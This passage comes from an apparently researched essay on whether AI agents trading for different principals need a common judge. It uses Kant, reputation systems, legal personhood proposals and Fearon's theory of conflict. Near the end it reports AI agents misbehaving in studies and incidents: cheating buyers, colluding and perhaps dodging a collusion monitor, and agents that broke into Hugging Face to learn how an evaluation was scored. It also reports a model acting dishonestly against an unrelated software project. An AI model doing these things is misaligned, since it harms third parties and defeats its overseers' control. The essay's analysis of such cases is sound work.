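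A good reputation also matters less to a dealer who is about to retire. But the legal scholar Barak Richman points out that many dealers wanted to leave the business to their children, which kept them honest up to their last deal. Ultra-Orthodox dealers would also have had to leave their religious community if they ran off with the stones. Richman's later *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that trust among the merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration, so the system Bernstein described does not seem to maintain itself.

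### Do AI agents have a reputation to lose?

These cases suggest four conditions for private judges to succeed. Traders need lasting identities, so that a bad record follows them. They need shared records that others will consult. They must expect enough future trade to make a good reputation valuable. And they must stand to lose a lot by leaving, as did a dealer whose children, neighbours and customers all belonged to the same trade.

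AI agents can easily trade often enough. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million agent payments made over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. Many such payments are not trade between independent parties, as the earlier figures on x402 showed. But an agent that buys data every few minutes has far more future deals to protect than a merchant who crossed the Alps for each fair. An agent set up for one purchase and then deleted has no future deals to protect, though its principal may.

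Shared records exist too, but so far they are poor. ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a public standard for registering agents on blockchains and posting reviews of them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to mid-May. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like groups of fake accounts under common control. Removing their reviews left 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum with no valid review, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. The standard forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Posting a fake review typically cost about half a cent or less on the two cheaper blockchains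 and five and a half cents on Ethereum.

A better way of calculating ratings can make fake reviews less useful. Ramji and colleagues ignore reviews and rate a seller by chains of payments that start from sellers the buyer already trusts, so invented customers count for little unless real payments connect them to those sellers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarities between customers. But a payment shows only that somebody paid, and the buyer of the labelled images might have paid before finding the bad boxes. A buyer who is new to the market also has no trusted sellers to start from.

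The bigger problem is that an agent's owner can delete it and start the same software under another name, whereas a medieval merchant could not easily become somebody else. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this whitewashing. In the earlier example, refusing to pay damages cost a trader $720 because his record followed him. If a new name costs a dollar and strangers trust it as much as the old one, refusing costs only a dollar, and nobody will pay the $200 in damages. The judge's record would matter only if starting again cost at least $200, the gain from cheating.

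Traders can make it harder for a cheat to start again under a new name by distrusting every newcomer. The diamond club required applicants to have two years in the industry and pay $5,000, let members object to them, and then put them on probation for two years. Such rules would make a renamed cheat earn back his position slowly, but honest newcomers would have to go through the same process.

A good record can even make cheating more attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that handles more of other people's money as its reputation improves. Suppose the agent earns a 5% fee, could steal half of what it handles, and would have to spend $2,000 to start again. With $1,000 in its care, stealing brings in $450 more than the fee, which is less than the cost of starting again. With $100,000, stealing brings in $45,000 more. Future fees may still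 keep the agent honest, but they deter it less if it can quickly rebuild its reputation under a new name. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that buyers can lose any amount to a well-rated seller, because a rating doesn't limit how much they entrust to it. Deposits that an agent forfeits if it cheats would reduce the temptation, at some cost to honest agents.

Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, its entry in a registry, from its economic identity, whoever ultimately gains or loses. ERC-8004 provides only a protocol identity. The owner can also transfer the entry, which is a token, so a cheat could buy a good reputation as well as abandon a bad one. Even if the entry is never sold, its reputation can mislead because the owner may replace the software behind it. Two years of good reviews are little evidence of how a model installed yesterday will behave. *Distributed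 General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work has not fully solved how to link a user, the code and the responsible party in a way that others can check.

The obvious remedy is to tie each agent to its principal, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, so that a buyer can give less weight to fifty positive reviews that all come from one owner's agents. A known company would then meet the condition of lasting identity even if it replaced its agents every hour, because it would carry their record and could not change its own name as easily. But the paper compares this to the checks that stop people from opening several accounts online, which often depend on state-issued documents, or on phone numbers and credit cards issued after an identity check. The private judge's record would therefore still depend partly on the state's identity records.

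Agents of identified firms that trade regularly can therefore meet all four conditions, provided somebody keeps honest records. Anonymous agents on open registries mostly don't meet the conditions yet, and the number of such agents isn't evidence that they do.

### What success would show against Kant

If AI agents built a market as orderly as the diamond trade at its best, that would count against the view that people without a state end up fighting. It would count less against Kant, because the threat he described exists even if no one fights. Still, a long record of peaceful rulings would make leaving the state of nature much less urgent in practice, and his argument gives no reason to expect such a record to be short.

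A boycott is not violence in Kant's sense, because refusing to trade with someone takes nothing that belongs to him. A market that relies only on boycotts can therefore punish cheats without anyone forcing a private opinion on them. But a boycott doesn't give the winner what he is owed. A dealer who loses a $50,000 case and decides to retire can ignore his photograph on the wall and keep the money unless a court makes him hand it over.

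A peaceful market also does not bind people outside it. The club could hear a dispute with a non-member only if both sides signed an agreement to arbitrate. Suppose one member sells a diamond to another, and a woman who has never heard of the club says that a thief took it from her. The arbitrators can decide which dealer should bear the loss if she is right, but not whether the diamond is hers, because she never agreed to let them.

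## Does the argument apply to AI agents, which may not be persons in Kant's sense?

Kant defines a person as someone who can be held responsible for his actions, and a thing as something that cannot. Only persons can owe one another anything, so only persons can be in a state of nature. Two thermostats that keep resetting the temperature of the same hall are not in a state of nature, though the tenants who own them may be.

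"A dispute between AI agents" can mean a dispute between the firms that use them, between companies that the agents run, or between agents with claims of their own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) separates two reasons for treating an AI system as a legal person. It may be convenient, as it is with companies, or the system may matter morally in its own right. An agent would need a judge for a different reason in each case. An agent that is only a tool does not need one, although its owner might.

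### If the agents are tools

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) call AI systems "non-personal agents" and argue that existing law already attributes their conduct to identifiable human principals. For example, employers are liable for what their employees do at work, and firms can make contracts through software. Gervais and Nay think these doctrines solve the practical problems that others want AI personhood to solve. On this view, the dispute over the 400 badly cropped boxes is between the buying firm and the selling firm. Each agent's reading of "defective" counts as its firm's, and the $600 belongs to one firm or the other.

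If both firms are in Ohio, they are already in a rightful condition, because Ohio has a legislature, courts and officers who enforce judgments. They remain in it whether employees or software do their buying and selling. If the seller's agent takes $600 from the buyer's account based on its own count, the seller has bypassed a court that could have decided the dispute, which is harder to excuse than the same act in a state of nature. A large share of agent commerce already takes place under law like this, and there Kant's argument gives people a reason to use the courts they have.

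The argument also suggests how to design AI agents as tools. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) draws on the same part of Kant to argue that when moral duties conflict, an autonomous machine should respect people's rights as public law defines them before it acts on any disputed ethical view. Wright mainly criticizes the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people said online whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. They tended to favor the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status. A car that acted on those preferences would treat people as unequal, however many respondents shared them.

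Legal duties also suit machines because they concern only outward conduct. Software can pay what a contract requires without having any motive, whereas Kant's ethics also concerns the motive for paying. An agent therefore need not be a person to act rightfully.

Sometimes the law gives no single answer. In an example Wright borrows, one rule requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and an official puts a stop sign in front of a base. Wright argues that nobody can rightfully enforce either duty until a legislature or court resolves the conflict. More than one resolution may be acceptable, but the legislature or court has to choose one. By the same reasoning, a well-designed buyer's agent would put the question of what "defective" means to a court, or to an arbitrator both firms had accepted, rather than enforce its own reading, even if it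 was 95% confident in that reading.

Wright says less about what to do before a ruling, when payment is due on Friday and the ruling will take three months. For a runaway trolley, Wright suggests violating as few rights as possible until the law is clear. That suggestion doesn't help with the payment, because paying and not paying could each violate exactly one right.

### Principals without a usable judge

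A court can be entitled to decide a case and still be useless to the parties. If suing costs $2,000, the seller has little assurance of being paid $600. It can deliver first only if it trusts the buyer, and public enforcement was meant to end that reliance on trust. The two firms are still not back in a state of nature, because either can take the other to court and neither may judge its own case. But the state has failed them, and Kant's argument gives it a reason to provide cheaper courts or to back cheaper private ones.

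Slow courts are a smaller problem than they seem. An agent that orders something every five minutes will place almost 26,000 orders during a ninety-day lawsuit, and each could lead to the same dispute about cropped boxes. One ruling on what "defective" means in the firms' contract would settle them all. Slow courts do more harm when every order raises a new question, or when an agent must know within seconds whether to release money.

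Principals in different countries may be subject to two courts that disagree, which is worse than having one court that is expensive to use. Wright points out that legitimate legal systems resolve the same conflict differently. In some US states an injured person who was partly at fault recovers nothing, while in others that fault matters little or not at all. Suppose the courts of Ontario would count a badly cropped box as defective and the courts of Kenya would not. A buyer in Toronto and a seller in Nairobi could then each win at home, and neither court would have authority over both. Kant thought states are in a state of nature with one another, so on his view there is no higher court to choose between the verdicts.

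Private firms can often ensure that they have a common judge by agreeing on a court or an arbitrator before they trade. When AI agents act for states, such an agreement depends on the states' continued consent. If two navies' agents disagree about which of them may use a radio frequency, the navies have a common judge only if their governments accept one. This case is the closest to the one Kant describes, and it would be the same if the navies used human officers.

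### If the agents run companies

The law can treat something that is not human as a person. Churches, universities and trading companies, for example, own property and go to court in their own names. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) observes that corporations, trusts and states have legal agency without being conscious, so an AI system's lack of consciousness is no obstacle to giving it a similar status.

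Such persons depend on public law for their existence. Kant held that the state may abolish foundations and knightly orders if it compensates their living members. He could not have said this about human beings, whose right to freedom does not come from the state. So two AI agents with the status of companies can't be in a state of nature as two strangers on an island can. Companies exist only because a state creates them, and that state also has laws and courts to govern them. Only companies created by different states can lack a common judge, as the firms in Toronto and Nairobi did.

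Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies, is considering a company of this kind. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, for a 30-month trial. An AI agent would manage each AIC, which could sue and be sued and would have a single owner, called its member. Participants would have to accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes over their AICs' transactions, so two AICs in a dispute over labelled images would already have had a judge when they made their contract.

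The draft would also presume that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training, and that it intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. So an AIC could hardly defend itself by arguing that nobody there meant to deliver bad boxes.

Delaware's plan is contested and unfinished. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the governor in October asking for documents. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November.

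In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the proposal, arguing that a legal form creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework with industry. Two months earlier, Nay and Gervais had argued that AI systems do not need to be persons. The two positions are compatible because in Delaware's draft the legal person is the company, and the AI agent only manages it.

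The objection that fits Kant best is that limited liability breaks his rule that people may bind one another only equally, because a company's owner can profit from its contracts without answering personally for its debts. The draft gives the member this protection as long as the AIC has enough capital. But it also requires the member to add capital when the AIC runs short, and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Depending on how courts read this, the member could have less protection than the owner of an ordinary company.

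Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, worry more broadly that companies consisting only of machines would be a slippery slope towards AI systems whose accumulated rights disempower humans. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 to leave liability for AI with existing persons, natural or legal. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that unless autonomous commerce has an accountable legal home in the United States, it will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They may be right, but somebody who wants to be untraceable has little reason to register a company, name its owner and keep a log of its decisions, so the new legal form will probably attract mostly firms that courts could already reach.

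### If nobody owns the agent

Delaware's draft would dissolve an AIC that has no member, so it would not help agents without an owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps trading for years after its owner dies. Legally, this agent still has an owner, because a dead person's property passes to heirs or to the state, but the new owner may never have heard of it. The case is harder when the owner hides behind shell companies, or when strangers around the world wrote the software and nobody controls it. The researchers expect ownerless agents to become common, though they give no number.

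In these cases a judge is available but a party is missing. Suppose the buyer paid such an agent $600 in advance and an Ohio court finds the labels defective. The court can rule that the buyer is owed a refund, but it has nobody to order to pay it. Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship and pay the claim from the proceeds. Ships can do great damage while their owners are far away, and the rule does not require anyone to believe that the ship did wrong. A court could likewise seize an agent's money if somebody within its jurisdiction holds it.

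Leibo and colleagues would go further and make such agents limited persons in law. This adds little to a power of seizure when the agent owes money, but it matters more when the agent is owed money. If the buyer has the images but has not paid, and nobody owns the seller's agent, nobody has a claim to the $600 and the buyer keeps the images for nothing. If the agent were a legal person, it could sue for the money. But it is unclear who would be worse off without that right, unless the agent has interests of its own or its suppliers are waiting for their share.

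The same paper raises the possibility that traders could come to trust one AI system to decide a certain kind of dispute, and go on trusting it after its owner had disappeared. They would then have a judge that nobody could correct or dismiss.

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood or consciousness, and that four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. One motive is to keep humans accountable for harm. The Idaho Legislature's *Prohibition of AI Personhood* (2022) is among the state's rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit. Under it, a seller in Boise can still sue the firm behind a buyer's AI agent, but has no one to sue if there is no firm.

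Hoel and Aguirre would prevent ownerless AI agents by requiring every AI system to be registered and under human control. Leibo and colleagues answer that a duty on owners fails when no owner can be found. Both are right about part of the problem. A register would make ownerless agents rarer, and seizing their assets would deal with many of those that remained. Neither measure requires a legislature to decide whether an AI agent is a person.

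### If an agent is a person

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense. For Rawls, a person has a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires the ability to feel. An AI system with both would be what Rawls calls a "self-authenticating" source of claims, meaning that its claims would count because they were its own, not because they served somebody else. They do not believe that current systems have these capacities or that future ones will develop them spontaneously, but they think engineers may soon be able to build them in.

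Hoel and Aguirre disagree. They argue that a person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences, and that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all. Even a conscious system might not qualify as a person, since frontier systems increasingly run as swarms, which makes it hard to say where one subject ends and the next begins.

Kant's work can support either answer. He says that each human being has a right to freedom by virtue of their humanity. But his definition of a person requires only someone who can answer for their actions, and he did not think that reason was limited to humans by definition. If an AI system could act freely in his sense, the argument about judges would apply to it unchanged, and it would not have to defer to another agent's reading of a contract.

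An agent with claims of its own would not have to defer to its principal either. It could dispute the terms on which the selling firm employs it, and could ask for a judge in that dispute too. A court that represented only humans would then impose a one-sided will on it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that such systems would be persons, but they would rethink what humans and AI systems owe each other, since the two differ in what counts as the same individual and in what it takes to go on existing. For example, if one of a thousand copies of an agent signs a contract, a judge would have to decide whether the other 999 must perform it.

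This possibility also affects proposals that look purely practical. Leibo and colleagues want to split personhood into parts, so that an AI system could be held responsible for damage without having, say, a vote. One of their precedents is the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners let their slaves trade with, which limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. Kant considers the category of beings who have duties but no rights, says that they would be slaves or serfs, and leaves the category empty. The split is harmless for a tool or a company, whose duties are really somebody else's, but it would seriously wrong a person. Legislators who adopt it therefore need to be fairly sure that the systems it covers are not persons, which is probably a safe assumption for today's systems.

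### Do two perfectly honest agents need a judge?

Suppose the two agents in the labelling dispute are perfectly honest and share everything they have: the images, their instructions, records of how other contracts use the word "defective", and their estimates of who is right. The seller's agent still counts 4% of the labels as defective, and the buyer's agent 8%.

AI agents can disagree even when they know each other's estimates. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot put different probabilities on the same event if they start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. But agents that different companies have trained on different data need not start from the same beliefs. The theorem also covers only estimates. The agents might agree that there is a 60% chance that an Ohio court would count the cropped boxes and excuse the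 buyer from paying, and still not know what the buyer owes today. Paying $240, the seller's expected share of the $600, could be a sensible settlement, but either firm may refuse it because the buyer owes either the full $600 or nothing.

So honesty and shared data do not remove the need for a judge. The firms need one if the agents are tools, and the agents need one if they are persons. Wright reads Kant as saying that even perfectly ethical people need a judge. The two sides may well remain on good terms, and they could even settle the dispute over the $600 with a coin toss if both had agreed to abide by it. The result would then have more authority than either agent's analysis, however careful.

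The problem would remain even if both firms used the same model, because its copies would often disagree. Most language models generate text partly at random, so one model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The firms will also have given it different instructions. The buyer's copy has the information that the images will train a program to find the edges of objects, and the seller's copy has information about what other customers have accepted.

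Suppose the firms remove these differences by giving both copies the same instructions and switching off the randomness. The copies will now agree about every box, which would make disputes rarer. But the firms have only obtained the same opinion twice, so if the model misreads "defective", both copies will misread it. Somebody also had to write the shared instructions, and the outcome may depend on whether they mention the edges of objects.

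The agreement also lasts only until one firm updates its software. Unless the firms have promised each other to accept whatever this version of the model concludes, a buyer who dislikes the shared answer can overrule its own agent and count the boxes again. If they have promised this, they have appointed an arbitrator and do not need the second copy.

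## Do AI agents with opposed principals end up in destructive conflict?

Two agents can need a judge without ever fighting. If a fight would harm both of them, there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer, so opposed principals lead to destructive conflict only when something also keeps their agents from settling.

### Why fight when fighting is expensive?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raised this question about states, and most of his answer also applies to AI agents. Suppose agents A and B both want a block of computing time worth $100. They can divide it, or they can fight, each trying to shut the other out until one has it all. Fighting costs each side $10.

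Suppose A and B are disputing $100, and a fight would cost each of them $10. If both think A would win 55% of the time, A expects to end up with $45 from fighting, and B expects $35. Any split that gives A more than $45 and less than $65 is better for both than a fight. This range is $20 wide, the total cost of the fight. In general, if A wins with probability p, and fighting costs A and B fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any split in which A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon proves that this range exists as long as the parties can divide the prize and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

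Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70%, while B puts its own at 60%. They can't both be right, because the two chances should add up to 100%. A demands at least $60 and B at least $50, so no split of $100 satisfies both. Together they expect to win $30 more than the prize is worth, while fighting would cost them only $20 in total. If fighting cost each side more than $15, they could settle despite their disagreement.

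A and B could share what they know, and Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. He sees the obstacle as private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. A gets a better split if B thinks A is strong, so B has little reason to believe what A says about its strength. Even if both were honest, AI agents with different training might still disagree.

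Parties may also fight because they can't commit to a settlement. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today and will divide the prize next year, when A will have better hardware and would win a fight 90% of the time. B expects $40 from fighting now. If B waits, A will not accept less than $80, so B can get at most $20. A would promise B $45 next year to avoid a fight today, but once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise. So B attacks now, although both would be better off if A could commit to keeping it.

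Some prizes, such as a domain name, seem impossible to share. The agents could toss a coin for it, but that works only if the loser accepts the result instead of fighting. Powell (2006) therefore argues that the problem posed by indivisible prizes is really a commitment problem.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's account to artificial general intelligence (AI systems about as capable as people at most tasks) and adds the danger of incompatible commitments. If A and B each make an irrevocable demand for $60 before learning what the other has demanded, they will fight even though both can keep their word.

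Clifton thinks such systems might be better than states at solving the other problems. They could let an opponent inspect a copy of themselves, or jointly build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. But an agent that stops to do this may fall behind its rivals, and AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. A somewhat better ability to make commitments could even make things worse, because it would also make threats more credible. Training could also produce agents that like conflict. An agent rewarded for scoring higher than its opponents may learn to accept a small loss to inflict a larger one.

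### What would a judge change?

A judge who can enforce rulings would solve the commitment problem. B could accept A's promise of $45 next year because the judge would make A pay. The judge would also make the loser of the coin toss hand over the domain name. If A and B had each committed to demanding $60, the judge could release both from their commitments and divide the prize another way.

A judge would not make A and B agree about their chances. Suppose they are as confident about a ruling as they were about the fight, and a hearing costs each of them $2. A now demands at least $68 and B at least $58, so they are further from a settlement than before. But failing to settle now costs them $4 in total instead of $20. A cheap court may therefore hear many disputes and still prevent most of the damage, so the number of disputes is a poor measure of how well it works.

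Private information is harder for a judge to handle. A court can order both sides to open their records, but a party may prefer to fight if its records would reveal a weakness that its opponent could exploit later. A judge also can't offer a better settlement to an agent that wants to harm its opponent more than it wants the prize. And a ruling helps only if the loser obeys it. If A expects $60 from fighting and the judge awards it $50, A will obey only if defiance costs it more than $10.

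Fearon also argues that the lack of a common authority cannot explain war by itself, because it does not explain why the parties fail to reach a bargain. That is a good reply to anyone who reads Kant as predicting constant fighting, but not to Kant himself. If A gets $55 in a peaceful split because it would probably win a fight, the split still depends on force.

### Do rules help if somebody enforces them?

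The theory explains when agents might fight, but not how often they will. Researchers have tried to find out by having language models play games. In an early simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents began by robbing one another and ended up obeying a single sovereign, much as in Hobbes's account. Models have changed too much since then for this result to be good evidence about today's agents.

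Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave agents no institution. In each round, two agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, 20 with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

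When the agents did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the opening round. With three agents, the figure was 81.3%. With two agents who could send each other messages, it was 42.5%, although nothing bound them to keep their word. When two agents knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. In the last round, neither agent has future rounds to protect, so each expects the other to attack. That removes the reason to keep the peace in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

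These figures depend on the game's design as much as on the models. The agents were told that a surprise attack gives the attacker the best outcome, and the game ended before anyone could retaliate. They also had nothing to divide, so they could not seek the kind of settlement Fearon describes. The experiment does show that current models will strike first when the incentives favour it, and that even unenforced promises can help.

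In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several arrangements that might get selfish agents to cooperate. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. One of their four games was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, averaged over the four games.

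| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners and see each new partner's past moves | 23–32% |
| Repetition | Agents keep playing with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | A program chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts | The game makes payments that the agents agreed on beforehand | 80% |

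For example, a contract in the prisoner's dilemma could make a player who exploits a partner give that partner 2 points. Exploiting a partner would then earn 1 point and cooperating would earn 2, so even a selfish player would cooperate. The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored best. Cooperation then rose to almost 100% with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of these.

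The weak result for reputation counts against private judges who can only keep records, like the one Milgrom and colleagues modelled. The experiment's design may partly explain the result, since the agents saw only three rounds of history and were not told which past moves had been justified. But showing them more, including how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, produced the lower figure of 23%.

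Enforcing a rule restrains AI agents much more than writing it down. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms decide how much to produce of two products. The firms often divided the market, each taking over one product, which lets them act like monopolists at their customers' expense. The researchers ran 90 markets in each condition, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in half the markets. Adding a written ban to the firms' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a program detected signs of collusion and fined firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profits, severe collusion occurred in five of the 90 markets.

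The program watched some of the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs while still colluding in other ways. The experiment also shows a harm that bargaining between the parties will not prevent. The two firms were cooperating, so neither would have had a complaint to bring to a private judge they had both chosen.

Simulated people respond to enforcement in a similar way. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played people with an opportunity to commit a crime. They committed far more crimes when their instructions suggested that offenders rarely got into trouble.

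However, agents may not join an institution that could punish them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group whose members could fine and reward one another and a group whose members could not. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's common fund. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with fines almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time and contributed an average of 5.4. In the human experiment that the researchers adapted, about 93% of participants had joined the group with fines by the end. All the AI models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

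Even enforced rules fail if no available rule can satisfy everyone. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents fished a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. The fish they left behind doubled each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven fish per round, from its catch or its savings, or it dropped out for good. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the game enforced every law that passed. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in each condition.

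When fish were plentiful, the group avoided starvation for all twelve rounds in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. The difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. When the lake could eventually feed only four of the five, the group avoided starvation in none of the 40 runs without laws and one of the 40 with them.

The agents considered removing a member so the others could eat, but when the preview of a law named the member who would have to go, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. They were also poor judges in their own case. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws it had proposed 85% of the time if the preview named another agent, but 3% of the time if it named Qwen. A neutral judge could have applied such a law more evenly, but there would still have been too little food for the fifth agent. Starting with a common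 reserve of 100 fish helped more. It raised the number of runs in which agents survived without starvation from one to 11, and in nearly all of those 11, all five agents were still present.

When an institution enforced rules in these experiments, a program could check whether an agent had broken them. None of the institutions had to decide what a word like "defective" means. The results are therefore decent evidence that enforcement changes what agents do, but they don't test whether agents would accept a judge's reading of a disputed contract.

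### Bad deals

Financial loss is the harm researchers have studied most directly, though mostly with imaginary money. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents bought and sold goods for different users. Five models each controlled 20 of the agents for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions to trade honestly, agents running every model sometimes promised the same item to more than one buyer. They made 71 such attempts in all, and 107 when they had sales targets and deadlines.

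Most of these double promises look more like carelessness than conflict. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and doing so would presumably prevent many of these disputes without a judge. But a user can also tell an agent to cheat. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through although the item was unavailable or worse than described. Under instructions to exploit other traders, the figure rose to 33.4%. The increase varied greatly by model, with GPT-5.4 going from 13.9% to 55.5% and GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

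Cheating also raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per tested agent, mostly through sales of goods that the sellers never had. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings on the assumption that a buyer who inspected an item would discover the problem and refuse it, the gain from cheating shrank from about $13 to 53 cents. The recalculation uses trades that had already happened, and real cheats would adapt, but it suggests that a simple right to inspect and refuse could remove most of the profit. The simulation includes no way to resolve a dispute over whether an item was worse than described.

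A market with real goods also provides some evidence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week at the company's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part with $100 each, and that stronger models negotiated better prices. The people with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals.

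The users were colleagues in one office, so the experiment can't show how agents behave when their users distrust one another. It does show a kind of loss that a judge would rarely address, because a bad price is not a breach of contract and people don't complain about losses they don't know about.

### Break-ins

AI agents have also attacked organisations that had no dispute with their principals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

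The break-in is a poor example of Fearon's problem. OpenAI and Hugging Face were not bargaining over anything, and OpenAI's agents were pursuing something their principal had not asked for, so better terms between the two companies would not have prevented it. The companies also had access to a court. METR could establish facts but had no authority to decide what OpenAI owed anyone. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court will decide that claim unless the two sides settle.

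*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a similar problem at the UK AI Security Institute in the same month. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute says that no harm resulted. Both the institute and Anthropic published assessments, and Anthropic frankly called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the institute ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so neither is a neutral judge of what either owes the project's maintainer.

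These incidents are closer to sabotage than to a bad bargain, because the agents acted against somebody else's systems without permission. Both happened during tests. They show that agents can cause conflicts their principals didn't want, but neither incident involved two principals' agents attacking each other.

### Agents that work for states

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) worries about AI agents that states use for attack and defence in cyberspace. In its hypothetical scenario, an attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get it into a network faster, while the defending agent might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Each would be doing its job well, but together they could escalate an exchange that neither government wanted.

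The scenario is plausible because it contains the obstacles that Fearon describes. States keep their cyber weapons secret, and no common authority holds them to their promises. The high cost of a war should make it easier for them to settle. If the fight over the computing time cost A and B $40 each instead of $10, they would demand only $30 and $20, despite their overconfidence, and could easily agree. But a higher cost helps only if the agents take it into account. An agent whose only goal is to get into a network may ignore what a war would cost the people it works for. SIPRI therefore wants human oversight and procedures to stop escalation.

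Interacting programs have already helped cause large financial losses. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion, according to SIPRI. Those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents and were not in conflict, but they reacted to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

The evidence is thinnest for physical harm. None of the experiments or incidents described here involved an injury. SIPRI imagines laboratory agents that fail to coordinate their safety measures and release a dangerous pathogen, but that would be an accident, not a conflict. A conflict between states' cyber agents could hurt people if it reached hospitals or power grids. Each government might then have logs that seem to show the other side's agent struck first, with no common court to decide between them.

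## Can an AI agent bind its principal to arbitration, and what makes the award count?

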